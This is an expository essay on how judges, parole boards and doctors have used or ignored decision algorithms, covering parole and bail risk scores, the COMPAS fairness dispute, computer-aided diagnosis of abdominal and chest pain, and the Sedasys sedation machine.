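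Federal parole began in 1910, when each penitentiary had its own board, made up of the warden, the prison physician and an official from Washington. A single national board replaced them in 1930, according to the US Department of Justice's *History of the Federal Parole System* (2003). In the early 1970s this board, which became the US Parole Commission in 1976, adopted the Salient Factor Score, which originally gave a prisoner up to 11 points for nine facts, including prior convictions, age at first imprisonment, heroin use and schooling. Officials looked up the score and the severity of the offence in a grid, which gave a range of months to serve. They could go outside the range if they gave written reasons, but most decisions stayed inside it.

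The board had helped to develop these guidelines, and the ranges largely reflected its own past practice, so the grid made its members more consistent without handing their work to anyone else. The grid also treated the seriousness of the crime separately from the risk of reoffending. Both features probably made it easier to accept than a prediction alone. Congress later abolished parole for federal crimes committed from November 1987 onwards, so the score lost most of its purpose.

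### Interviews in Pennsylvania

*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) opens with a study of parole in Pennsylvania by John Carroll and colleagues. Prisoners with a maximum term of two years or more came up for parole halfway through that term. Prison staff wrote a summary recommendation, a case analyst reviewed it, and an interviewer met the prisoner and made a final recommendation to the board. The interviewer also rated the prisoner's prospects under supervision, risk of future crime, risk of dangerous crime and potential for assault.

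Interviewers, some of whom were board members, saw 1,035 prisoners between October 1977 and May 1978, and the board made final decisions on 743 of them. It granted parole in 84.7 percent of these cases and followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one. Any skill in these decisions therefore had to come from the interviewers.

About a quarter of the parolees failed within a year, for example by committing a crime, absconding or breaking a condition of their release. None of the interviewers' ratings predicted any of the outcomes. The highest correlation was .06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A model based on three facts (the type of offence, the number of convictions and the number of prison rule violations in the last year of imprisonment) reached .22. Among parolees convicted of new crimes, the interviewers' ratings of assaultive potential correlated at .27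 with the seriousness of the crime, while whether the parolee had used heroin correlated at .45.

The model predicted parole failure poorly, and the interviewers did barely better than chance. Suppose a quarter of parolees fail, and each method sorts them into a riskier half and a safer half. With the model's correlation of .22, about 35 percent of the riskier half would fail and 15 percent of the safer half. With the interviewers' correlation of .06, the rates would be about 28 and 22 percent.

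The board's decisions would have hidden only a little of the interviewers' skill, even if it kept the worst risks in prison, where they could not fail on parole. The board released 85 percent of the prisoners, and refusing the bottom 15 percent would shrink a correlation by roughly a fifth. The interviewers could also see all three facts the model used.

Dawes and colleagues mention that researchers had tested a compromise in a few settings by showing experts a model's output and letting them try to improve on it. The experts did worse than the model alone. American courts later adopted much the same arrangement.

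### A simulated gain

The strongest modern case for the tools comes from a 2018 study of bail in New York City by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers used the fact that some judges are much more lenient than others, although they see similar cases. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, because their behaviour was on record. They had an algorithm choose which of these to jail as well, until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. They then compared the crimes committed by the defendants who were left with those committed by defendants the stricter judges had released.

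In simulations of bail decisions, using an algorithm's risk predictions to choose whom to jail could cut crime (counting missed court dates) by up to about 24 percent without jailing more people. Alternatively, it could cut the number jailed by about 42 percent with no increase in crime. The algorithm could achieve such gains while also reducing racial disparities. A judge who cared only about these outcomes would have good reason to use it.

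But the simulation replaces the judge, while courts that adopt a tool almost always leave the decision to the judge. The simulation may also leave out some of the judge's aims. In a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and colleagues gave judges a risk score in some cases but not others. Its recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of cash bail decisions, and following the score alone would have led to worse decisions than the judges made. The trial covered only one county and one score, but it suggests that a tool a judge ignores is not necessarily the better predictor.

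### Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky had used some form of algorithm in bail decisions since the 1970s. In 2011, hoping to shrink its jail population, the state made the risk assessment mandatory. By default, judges were to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money up front, but they could decide otherwise. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that full compliance would have raised the release rate for these defendants by 37 percentage points. The rate rose by four points, from 63 to 67 percent, and within a couple of years had fallen below its starting level.

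The median Kentucky judge granted release without money bail to only 37 percent of these defendants, an override in about two cases out of three. Some judges granted it to more than 70 percent and others to almost none. The Intercept (2020) reported that nobody oversaw how judges used the scores and that judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

A 2019 study described by the Intercept found that judges were more likely to override a moderate score and demand cash when the defendant was Black. Stevenson told the Intercept that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones. A general dislike of algorithms would not produce that pattern. Albright studied Kentucky bail decisions from 2011 to 2013, when the tool's recommendations changed but the predictions behind them did not, and found that the recommendations themselves influenced judges'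 decisions.

Stevenson and Doleac suggest electoral pressure as a reason. Kentucky's trial judges must win elections, and voters are believed to punish a judge whose released defendant commits a crime but hardly notice when a harmless person is jailed. Detaining a defendant despite an official recommendation to release therefore protects the judge at little political risk. But the recommendation can also make leniency safer, because the judge can point to it if something goes wrong.

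Virginia has used a risk score in sentencing since 2002, aiming to divert the least risky quarter of nonviolent offenders from prison or jail. The median judge diverted only about 40 percent of the offenders recommended for diversion, and judges' rates ranged from around 20 to almost 70 percent. The overall diversion rate fell from 34 to 33 percent.

The score did influence Virginia's judges. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just on either side of the cutoff for diversion, who differed in little except the recommendation. Those who just qualified were six percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Sentences for higher-risk offenders rose by enough to cancel these reductions, so total incarceration stayed the same. If the score had helped judges identify dangerous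 offenders, this shift in sentencing should have reduced crime, but the researchers found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also appeared to use the score less over time. The 2024 version of the study likewise reports no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

The offenders' age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so the score rated them as higher risk. Judges have long been more lenient with young offenders because they consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old, and they remained so after the score was introduced. The score still made young offenders about four percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older ones, but the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Some of what looks like poor prediction by judges may therefore be a deliberate choice to accept more risk. If so, simulations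 like Kleinberg's overstate what a tool can add.

The score was not very informative. Even under ideal conditions, a prediction model explained less than 3 percent of the variation in reoffending, although it could still classify many offenders as higher or lower risk.

Virginia designed its separate score for sex offenders to permit longer sentences, raising the recommended maximum by 50, 100 or 300 percent for those with high scores. High scorers did get longer sentences, but judges were so lenient with low scorers that the average sentence fell. The researchers suspect that a low score gave judges political protection. They call this the Willie Horton hypothesis, after an offender who featured in attack advertisements in the 1980s.

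### A box on a form

Judges in Pennsylvania largely disregarded a sentencing tool. The legislature ordered the state's sentencing commission to develop it in 2010, and courts began using it in July 2020. It gives each defendant from 0 to 18 points for facts such as age and prior convictions. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges, as well as probation officers and commission staff. Only two of the judges consulted the tool regularly, and neither could remember a case in which it had made a difference. Five of the judges called it "useless" or "worthless".

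Pruss recruited only 17 percent of the judges she approached, and she discloses that she has campaigned against this kind of technology. But judges interested in risk tools were probably more likely to talk to her, so her sample should overstate how much judges use the tool. The commission's analysis also found that the tool had changed nothing.

The tool gave judges little to use. Between 2017 and 2019 the commission received more than 100 testimonies, overwhelmingly hostile, from civil liberties groups, academics and community organizations. Many witnesses feared that the tool would deepen racial bias, and probation officers complained that it would add to their workload. The commission responded by removing the most controversial parts one at a time. In the end, the judges' form left out the score and had a small box that read "Additional Information" for defendants with low or high risk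 and "NA" for everyone else.

The box was supposed to prompt judges to order a pre-sentence report on the defendant's background, which might lead them to choose an alternative to prison. Judges had settled habits about ordering these reports, and nearly half found them unhelpful. Following the box could also harm defendants facing short sentences, who might spend 60 days or more in jail waiting for the report. Some judges did not know the tool existed, and one phoned a supervisor during the interview to check.

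Pruss argues that lack of confidence in algorithms cannot explain this. Four of the judges vocally supported other risk tools, but only one of them regularly consulted this tool. A small majority of the judges supported risk assessment at some stage of the legal process, and many wanted more data at sentencing. Her argument is persuasive, since a box with the words "Additional Information" gives a judge no forecast to prefer or reject.

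Some of the judges' remarks do sound like a defence of jurisdiction. One told Pruss within ten seconds that they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Seven thought they were better at sentencing than other judges. Several thought the tool might help inexperienced judges but that they didn't need it, much as Meehl's clinicians accepted his studies as long as they applied to somebody else. Yet all but a few of these judges said they followed the state's sentencing guidelines, which limit their discretion far more than the tool does. Pride in their own judgment shaped how they talked about the tool, but they would probably have ignored it anyway.

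### The COMPAS dispute

The most famous objection to risk scores concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts in several states have used. In 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organization ProPublica compared its scores in Broward County, Florida, with defendants' records over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as medium or high risk. The company that made COMPAS replied that similar shares of the flagged defendants in each group went on to reoffend, so the ratings meant much the same for both.

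Both sides were right about the numbers. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, showed in 2017 how they fit together:

false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and m is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag. The Broward figures, rounded, were as follows:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
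|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (p) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged people who reoffended (v) | 63% | 59% |
| Reoffenders not flagged (m) | 28% | 48% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |

If somebody adjusted the tool until v was 60 percent and m was 40 percent for both groups, the false positive rates would still be 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants, because p, the rate of reoffending, differs between the groups. Unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool is perfect, no adjustment can make v, m and the false positive rate all equal across groups. The same constraint applies to human judges, but their errors are harder to tabulate because they don't write down a score.

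Even with a better formula, people must still make a moral choice about which errors to equalize. There are also doubts about p itself, since arrest records partly reflect where the police look. Pennsylvania's commission accepted this point and switched from predicting rearrest to predicting reconviction. Koepke goes further in *Amicus brief on risk assessment instruments in Pennsylvania*, arguing that pretrial tools inevitably reproduce long-standing racial disparities and asking the state's supreme court not to order the use of such a tool in Philadelphia.

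A fair test compares the tool with what judges do without it, and the evidence from such comparisons is mixed. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that Virginia's score changed racial disparities in sentencing statewide, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in the length of Black defendants' sentences. But disparities grew in the courts where the score had the most influence. Black defendants tended to have higher scores, and judges also sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

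Another complaint is secrecy. The makers of COMPAS treated its formula as a trade secret, so defendants could not check or contest how it calculated their scores. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such scores if they came with written warnings about their limits and did not decide the sentence. Courts have otherwise done little to restrict these tools. The objection is strong because a tool simple enough for a court to publish on one page can predict just as well. Stevenson and Doleac cite research in which tools with only two inputs matched the accuracy of COMPAS, which could draw on 136.

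Critics of sentencing scores also say that sentencing involves more than predicting behavior. Courts punish people for what they have done, and may want to rehabilitate them or be lenient with someone who is less to blame. Pruss (2021), in *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion*, argues that risk scores blur the distinction between establishing a person's liability and deciding the sentence. The objection is weaker for bail, where the main legal question is whether a defendant will return to court without committing a crime in the meantime. It would also apply to a judge who estimates risk without a score, so it supports limiting the role of prediction more than it supports clinical judgment.

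### Turf, principle and self-protection

The community groups that testified in Pennsylvania had no jobs or status to protect from the tool. They made specific complaints, some of which outsiders could check. An outside audit found an unacceptable rate of false positives in the part of the tool that predicted violent crime, and the commission dropped that part. The groups' resistance was principled, even though it helped produce a useless tool. The leniency of Virginia's judges towards young offenders also has a principled basis, since it follows a long legal tradition that anyone can inspect. Giving white defendants more benefit from the same score has no such basis.

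Kentucky's overrides fit neither description well. Judges made them one at a time, without any campaign, and no rival profession was trying to take over bail. Fear of blame explains the overrides better, though it does not explain the racial difference. Stevenson and Doleac contrast Kentucky with New Jersey, where jail populations fell sharply after a broad bail reform that included a risk tool. New Jersey's judges depend on the governor for their jobs, and two successive governors had championed the reform. Because the reform did much more than introduce the tool, its success is weak evidence about risk scores, but it fits the idea that judges respond to whoever can end their careers. Outside pressure can also push towards detention. In August 2025 President Trump ordered officials to identify places that had largely abandoned cash bail, so that the government could consider withholding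 federal funds from them.

Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work in eight jurisdictions and found that the officers who administer risk assessments can override the scores, as judges can. Garrett and Monahan (2020) argue in *Judging Risk* that the tools will not reduce mass incarceration unless judges and lawmakers regulate how officials use them.

Virginia offers a hint of how that might work. Its judges followed the ordinary sentencing guidelines in about 80 percent of cases, twice the rate at which the median judge followed diversion recommendations. Judges had to give written reasons for departing from the guidelines, and since 2009 the legislature has formally considered compliance when deciding whether to reappoint them. But a judge could send a low-risk offender to prison against the score's recommendation and still comply with the guidelines, so no explanation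 was required. Requiring one would probably reduce careless overrides, and the written reasons would show which of the remaining overrides were worth keeping. Penalizing every override would be riskier, because it would also discourage leniency toward young offenders.

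## Computer-aided diagnosis in the emergency department

In the early 1970s F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues at the University of Leeds built a program to diagnose sudden abdominal pain. They chose the subject deliberately, as Hasman points out in a commentary on their work. The complaint was common, seven diagnoses covered more than 95 percent of the patients, and doctors could often check a diagnosis quickly. When a surgeon suspects appendicitis, an operation often shows within hours whether the appendix is inflamed, whereas judges and parole boards rarely get such a clear answer.

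### Bayes' rule at Leeds

The program needed two kinds of numbers from the records of earlier patients: how common each diagnosis was, and how often each symptom appeared among people with that diagnosis. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, combines them:

score for a diagnosis = share of patients who have it × share of those with finding 1 × share of those with finding 2 × …

Dividing each score by the total for all seven diagnoses turns it into a probability.

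Of the 304 patients in the first Leeds trial, 85 had appendicitis and 149 had "non-specific" pain, meaning that doctors found no cause for it. Among these two groups, the chance of appendicitis before anyone asks a question is 85 out of 234, or 36 percent. In an example with invented figures, the pain has moved to the lower right of the abdomen in 60 percent of appendicitis patients and 15 percent of the others. That is about 51 of the 85 and 22 of the 149, so if a new patient reports this, the chance of appendicitis rises to 51 out of 73, or 70 percent. If the muscles also tighten when the doctor presses on the abdomen, which (again with invented figures) happens in 70 percent of appendicitis patients and 20 percent of the others, the chance rises to 89 percent. The program does the same multiplication with more findings and more diagnoses.

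Hall and Round (1990), in *Bayes Theorem for the Clinician*, recommended the theorem to doctors because it makes every assumption explicit. The Leeds method multiplies the shares, and so makes the plainly false assumption that the findings are unrelated among patients with the same disease. If muscle tightening usually accompanies pain that has moved, the program counts some of the evidence twice and overstates the certainty of its diagnosis.

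The CLRC, a machine-learning centre at Royal Holloway, University of London, worked with an Edinburgh hospital on data from 6,387 patients with abdominal pain. Its simple Bayes program got 74 percent of diagnoses right, compared with 64 and 65 percent for two other algorithms.

The first Leeds trial ran for eleven months in 1971. Registrars, doctors partway through specialist training, recorded each patient's history and symptoms. The researchers entered these into the computer but kept its diagnoses from the surgical team. The program's top diagnosis was right for 91.8 percent of patients. The most senior doctor to see each patient was right for 79.6 percent, and the registrars for 77 percent. The senior doctors had an advantage because they often saw the patient hours later, when the signs were clearer.

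The senior doctors diagnosed appendicitis in 27 patients who had only non-specific pain, while the program did so in six. Surgeons performed about twenty unnecessary operations and left six people with appendicitis under observation for more than eight hours. Following the program in every case would have led to six unnecessary operations and no such delays. The program was therefore better at avoiding both false alarms and missed cases, so a different threshold for diagnosing appendicitis cannot explain its higher accuracy.

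But the conditions were favourable, because the patients were already on a surgical ward, experienced doctors collected the data, and the program's inventors ran the trial. When the researchers extended the trial to 552 patients, the program was 91.5 percent accurate and the senior doctors 81.2 percent. The doctors improved markedly as the trial went on, and the share of inflamed appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36 to 4 percent. After the trial ended in August 1972, the hospital's figures slipped back towards their old levels.

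### Eight hospitals

Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, tested the program at eight English hospitals with more than 250 doctors. They compared 4,075 patients seen before the program arrived with 12,662 seen afterwards. By then the program could draw on records of 6,000 patients from 13 countries.

The first doctor to see the patient, usually a junior, made the right diagnosis 45.6 percent of the time before the program came into use and 65.3 percent afterwards. Accuracy after tests and consultation rose from 57.9 to 74.2 percent. The share of appendicitis cases with a burst appendix fell from 23.7 to 11.5 percent, and the rate of operations that found nothing needing emergency surgery fell by almost half. The death rate fell from 1.20 to 0.92 percent, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

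The program itself was much less accurate than at Leeds. Its leading diagnosis was right in 68 percent of the cases where doctors used it, or just over 70 percent once the researchers added the obvious cases that doctors had not bothered to enter. Adams and colleagues attribute the gap to the program's use by junior doctors, since registrars had collected the original data.

Doctors were fairly willing to use the program. They ran it themselves in 44.5 percent of the cases where the trial encouraged them to, and a research assistant ran it for them in another 30 percent. Of the 76 who answered a survey, 94 percent wanted the system more widely available and only four disapproved of it on principle. Doctors were free to ignore the computer, and de Dombal's team had tried to prevent worries about turf by comparing it to a stethoscope, which nobody thinks of as making a diagnosis.

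### What the forms did without the computer

To use the program, doctors had to fill in a form listing the symptoms and signs to check. At four of the hospitals Adams and colleagues tried to separate the form's effect from the computer's. They divided 112 doctors into groups, giving some the forms alone, others the forms with a computer, feedback on their own performance, or both. These were the published results for the first doctor's diagnosis:

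| What the doctors had | Right diagnosis |
|---|---|
| No aid (before the trial) | 45.7% |
| Forms | 56.7% |
| Forms and computer | 64.8% |
| Forms, computer and feedback | 68% or more at every hospital |

The forms alone produced 11 of the 19 points gained by doctors who had both forms and a computer. A form makes a hurried junior doctor ask every question, and it can also prompt the doctor to decide on a diagnosis. Across the whole trial, the share of patients for whom the first doctor recorded no diagnosis fell from 14 to 2 percent. The researchers counted a missing diagnosis as an error, so a good part of the improvement came from more doctors recording one.

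In a British comparison from 1987, junior doctors correctly diagnosed 51 percent of patients without a structured form and 69 percent with one. At a Scottish hospital, diagnostic accuracy rose from 55 to 77 percent, although the computer's answers arrived too late to help much. Sutton (1989), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, concluded that much of the benefit came from structured data collection and some from feedback, and that future work should focus on these and drop the computer.

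The forms account for only part of the improvement. Doctors with both forms and a computer did eight points better than doctors with forms alone, and Adams and colleagues found in their statistical analysis that the computer contributed separately, by about as much as the forms. At hospitals that kept the forms but lost the computer, the rates of burst appendices and unnecessary operations moved back towards their old levels. Perhaps people fill in a form more carefully when their answers are used.

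No trial randomly assigned patients to diagnosis with or without the full system. The pooled gain in accuracy across ten before-and-after studies was 17 percentage points, but results varied greatly between hospitals. The size of the improvement is reasonably well established for junior doctors, but how much of it came from the computer is not. A hospital that kept the forms but stopped using the computer would have lost some accuracy, though much less than the headline figures suggest.

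### Chest pain and Cook County

When a patient has chest pain, the key decision is where to send them. Doctors worry about acute cardiac ischaemia, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle that may mean a heart attack, so they admit many people as a precaution. According to *Decision Rule Improves Cardiac Triage* (2003), as few as a quarter of the patients admitted for suspected ischaemia turn out to have had a heart attack or unstable angina, and fewer than 5 percent have a life-threatening complication.

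The cardiologist Lee Goldman used the records of thousands of patients to develop rules for this decision. Cook County Hospital, a large public hospital in Chicago, adopted a version that estimates the risk of a major complication over the next few days. A doctor first looks at the electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, for signs of a heart attack or ischaemia. The doctor then checks for low blood pressure, crackling sounds in both lungs that indicate fluid, and known heart disease that has become unstable. The doctor can use these findings to place the patient in one of four groups, from very low to high risk, without a computer.

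Reilly, in *Performance and potential impact of a chest pain prediction rule*, first checked the rule against decisions Cook County's doctors had already made. It would have sent 65 fewer patients to beds with continuous heart monitoring, or 31 percent of everyone in the study, and none of the 65 had a major complication. But 27 percent of the patients it rated very low risk had other illnesses that required a hospital bed. A doctor who rightly admitted one of them would have appeared to override the rule, because it covers only the heart.

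*Impact of a clinical decision rule on hospital triage of patients* (2002) reports how triage changed when the hospital's doctors began using the rule. Among patients who went on to have no major complication, doctors sent 21 percent to an observation unit or an ordinary ward, where care is cheaper, before the rule and 36 percent with it. Among patients who had a major complication, doctors had put 89 percent in a cardiac bed before and 94 percent afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the doctors surveyed thought the rule improved care.

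The rule was a partial success at Cook County, where nearly two thirds of the patients without complications still went to cardiac beds. The study compared two periods, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed to the result, and complications were too rare to measure safety precisely. Washington University's *Critical Review Form* (2019) adds that if the coronary care unit has no free bed or nurse, the patient goes elsewhere whatever the rule recommends.

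The ACI-TIPI (acute cardiac ischemia time-insensitive predictive instrument) instead estimates the probability, from 0 to 100 percent, that the patient has ischaemia at all. It uses the patient's age and sex, whether there is chest or left arm pain, whether that pain is the main complaint, and several features of the ECG.

*Use of the acute cardiac ischemia time-insensitive predictive instrument (ACI-TIPI)* (1998) describes a trial with more than 10,000 patients in ten emergency departments. The ECG machine printed the instrument's score at the top of only some patients' tracings. At hospitals with many coronary care beds but few other monitored ones, the share of patients without ischaemia who went to coronary care fell from 15 percent without the score to 12 percent with it. The effect was larger among unsupervised junior doctors, who sent home 56 percent of such patients when they had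 the score and 45 percent when they did not. Patients who had a heart attack or unstable angina were about as likely to be admitted with or without the score.

Neither tool solved the problem. *Patient Stratification for Improving Acute Chest Pain Management*, a 2026 paper on a machine-learning tool, reports that fewer than 10 percent of emergency patients with suspicious chest pain have a coronary emergency. Doctors often still keep these patients for hours of observation and repeated blood tests.

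### Why use stayed low

In 1987 seven health districts in north-west England tried the abdominal pain program. A year later only two still used it routinely. Clyma and Lancaster (1993) interviewed key staff for *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* and identified three main causes: consultants (senior specialists) did not support the program, junior doctors had a negative attitude, and there was too little clerical help.

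There is good evidence that data entry put doctors off. Staff had to write the findings on a form and then type them into a slow, bulky computer. Adams and colleagues surveyed mostly enthusiastic users, and 30 percent of them still said the system took too much time when they were busy. The hardware cost only £2,500, but several hospitals also relied on a part-time assistant.

The heart score had a similar history. An early version cut unnecessary coronary care admissions by 30 percent in a trial, but doctors needed a calculator to use it, and "no one would want to walk around with a calculator", as the researcher Joni Beshansky says in *Predictive instrument aids triage in ED*. Hospitals then put the percentages on wall charts, but staff pinned other papers over them. From 1993 the ECG machine could print the score automatically, which removed nearly all the data entry. The score still had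 only a modest effect on doctors' decisions in the 1998 trial, so data entry cannot have been the only obstacle.

Accuracy also varied from place to place, as these comparisons for abdominal pain show. The Edinburgh figures are for the Royal Holloway program, and the others are for versions of the Leeds program.

| Setting | Patients | Program right | Doctors right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds surgical ward | 304 | 92% | 80% (most senior) |
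| Urban emergency department | 1,196 | 65% | 66% |
| Three Scottish hospitals | 6,962 | 48–59% | 65% |
| Rural Norway | 77 | 53% | 65% |
| Edinburgh | 6,387 | 74% | 76% (consultants), 61% (juniors) |

One reason, suggested by Bayes' rule, is that a program using the Leeds proportions would overstate the chance of appendicitis in places where non-specific pain is more common. In the worked example, two findings raised that chance to 89 percent. In an emergency department with ten cases of non-specific pain for every appendicitis, the same findings would raise it only to 58 percent. Doctors also differ in what they record as muscle tightening, and the early database lacked gynaecological and urological conditions, which are common in emergency departments but not on a general surgical ward.

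The Scottish figures come from *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (1989), in which Sutton concluded that such programs had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain. Critics replied that doctors in the study often did not use the forms or the computer, and that the lowest-scoring version omitted gynaecological and urological conditions. These are fair points about the program's potential, but a doctor at one of those hospitals who preferred their own diagnosis was not showing algorithm aversion, because that diagnosis was the more accurate one. Todd and Stamper, in *The Formal Design and Evaluation of a Variety of Medical Diagnostic Programs*, also thought that limited accuracy was holding back the programs' spread.

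An experiment with chest pain patients gives the clearest evidence of doctors' confidence in their own judgment. Researchers attached a validated heart attack rule to the back of the emergency department's patient forms. Doctors reported looking at it for 115 of 252 patients (46 percent), and those with more training looked less often. Their most common reasons for disregarding it were confidence in deciding unaided and lack of time. Dietvorst and colleagues found that students lost trust in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, but that cannot explain why some doctors never looked at the rule at all.

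Some of that confidence was justified. The Edinburgh consultants were slightly more accurate than the program, and in a large European trial of computer-aided diagnosis, hospitals gained little when a senior doctor was the first to see the patient. This may also help to explain the failure in north-west England. The program needed the consultants' support, but they had the least to gain from it. The juniors, who had to do the typing, would have gained the most.

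Fear of liability is the explanation with the weakest support. Doctors may be sued for sending home a patient with a heart attack but seldom for filling a coronary care bed unnecessarily, so they do have an incentive to ignore a reassuring score. But liability was not among the three main obstacles in north-west England, or among the most common reasons doctors gave for disregarding the heart attack rule. At Cook County, the whole improvement came from patients at very low risk, whom doctors became more willing to place outside the cardiac units. Fear of a lawsuit should have made that change especially difficult, although a mistake is much less dangerous in an observation unit than at home.

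Patients think less of doctors who consult a computer, at least in experiments. *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2007) asked students to imagine that they had a possible ankle fracture or blood clot. The students rated a doctor who used a diagnostic aid as less capable than one who did not. *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?* (Shaffer, Probst and colleagues, 2013) tested whether seeking any kind of help makes a doctor look weak. It does not seem to, since participants marked down the doctor who used a computer aid but not the one who consulted an expert colleague. The reaction was stronger in participants who felt in control of their own health, and was unrelated to participants' attitudes to statistics.

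The participants were responding to written scenarios and were not in pain or seeing a doctor themselves. The experiments also don't show whether doctors avoid diagnostic aids because they expect this reaction. If they do, the ACI-TIPI has an advantage over the abdominal pain program, because a patient is unlikely to notice a doctor reading one more number at the top of an ECG.

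## Anesthesiologists and the Sedasys sedation machine

Unlike the computer aids in emergency departments, which only offered advice, Sedasys controlled the flow of a sedative into patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. Johnson & Johnson, which began developing the machine in 2000, meant it to remove the need for an anesthesiologist in the room. The American Society of Anesthesiologists opposed it for years, and the company stopped selling it in March 2016, less than a year and a half after the launch. Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) blamed the slow adoption partly on the society's campaign. The campaign probably did contribute, but the society had some evidence on its side, and the machine was also poor value for many hospitals.

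### A drug with a warning label

Gastroenterologists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies, often sedate patients with midazolam and an opioid painkiller, which a nurse can give under their direction. Propofol works faster and wears off sooner, but a patient can easily slip from drowsiness into unconsciousness and stop breathing properly. Under its American label, propofol should be given only by people who are trained in general anesthesia and are not also carrying out the procedure.

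In 2005 the American College of Gastroenterology asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to remove that warning. The American Society of Anesthesiologists objected. According to its *ASA Testifies Before FDA on Safe Use of Propofol* (2005), three anesthesiologists were the only witnesses at the hearing. All three wanted to keep the warning, and one ran a company that supplied anesthesia services to clinics. The FDA rejected the petition in August 2010. It found that the risks justified the added cost of an anesthesiologist, according to the society's *FDA Upholds ASA Stance on Safe Use of Propofol* (2010).

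The society was therefore defending this boundary against gastroenterologists and nurses before Johnson & Johnson applied to sell a machine. That is consistent with protecting its jurisdiction, but also with a sincere belief that the drug was dangerous when others administered it.

### How the machine set the dose

The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes how the machine tracked blood oxygen, heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and exhaled carbon dioxide. To test whether the patient was still responsive, the machine played a request through an earpiece, vibrated a handset and timed how long the patient took to squeeze it.

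A doctor or nurse entered a dose rate, initially no more than 75 micrograms per kilo per minute, or about 5 milligrams a minute for a 70-kilo patient. The machine calculated a starting dose from the patient's weight and gave it over three minutes. Staff had to wait three minutes between increases in the rate, and the machine limited the increases according to the patient's responses. Staff could also press a button to give an extra dose, about 17 milligrams for a 70-kilo patient, at most once every 90 seconds.

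Sedasys could lower the dose by itself but not raise it. If blood oxygen fell below 96 percent, the machine gave the patient more oxygen. At 92 percent it sounded an alarm, paused the propofol and later resumed at a lower rate. If oxygen fell further or the patient stopped breathing, the machine stopped the drug until somebody restarted it. The button for extra doses still worked during these alarms, though the machine displayed a warning. In the main trial, staff used the button in 77 percent of colonoscopies, and those doses made up about a quarter of the propofol the patients received.

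### What the trial compared

Ethicon Endo-Surgery, the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary behind Sedasys, tested it on 1,000 patients at eight American sites in 2007. Nurses without training in general anesthesia sedated all of them under a gastroenterologist's direction. They used propofol and the machine for a randomly chosen half, and the usual drugs without the machine for the rest. Some patients were having an upper endoscopy, in which a camera goes down the throat.

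The main measure combined how far a patient's blood oxygen fell below 90 percent with how long it stayed there. Twenty seconds at 85 percent, for example, would score 100. These were the averages:

| | Colonoscopy, Sedasys | Colonoscopy, usual drugs | Upper endoscopy, Sedasys | Upper endoscopy, usual drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 358 | 363 | 138 | 141 |
| Low-oxygen score | 17.8 | 98.8 | 38.6 | 60.2 |
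| Patients with an episode of low oxygen | 5% | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Minutes to recover | 2.7 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Doctors' satisfaction, out of 100 | 92.4 | 75.8 | 92.1 | 77.0 |
| Patients' satisfaction, out of 100 | 92.5 | 90.5 | 91.0 | 87.9 |

The oxygen result is convincing for colonoscopy, but the difference for upper endoscopy could be due to chance. Doctors clearly preferred the machine, and patients were about equally happy with or without it.

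In the trial, 12 Sedasys patients became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with five on the usual drugs. Five of the 12 briefly reached general anesthesia, compared with one in the other group, according to the FDA's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System; Ethicon Endo-Surgery, Incorporated's Petition for Review* (2011). FDA reviewers called this a "serious safety signal". Ethicon replied that none of the five had stopped breathing or run low on oxygen. Numbers this small could differ by chance, so the trial doesn't settle whether Sedasys carries a greater risk of oversedation.

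The trial was also far too small to measure rare disasters. None of the 496 Sedasys patients died, but that result is compatible with a true death rate as high as one in 165. Americans have about 14 million colonoscopies a year, so if everyone used the machine, a death rate of even one in 100,000 would mean 140 deaths a year.

The trial didn't compare Sedasys with an anesthesiologist. In its denial letter, quoted in The Hospitalist's *FDA Review of Propofol Administration Device in Limbo*, the FDA objected that it therefore could not judge the machine against propofol given as the label required. Ethicon replied that the machine would replace midazolam and opioids. That is a reasonable reply, but without the comparison nobody knows which was safer, so a preference for the anesthesiologist can't be called algorithm aversion.

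### Refusal and approval

In May 2009, an FDA advisory panel on anesthesiology devices voted 8 to 2 for approval. Its conditions were that one staff member do nothing but watch the patient and the machine, that users be trained in managing a patient's airway, and that the company launch the machine gradually and study its safety. The panel did not ask for an anesthesiologist on site.

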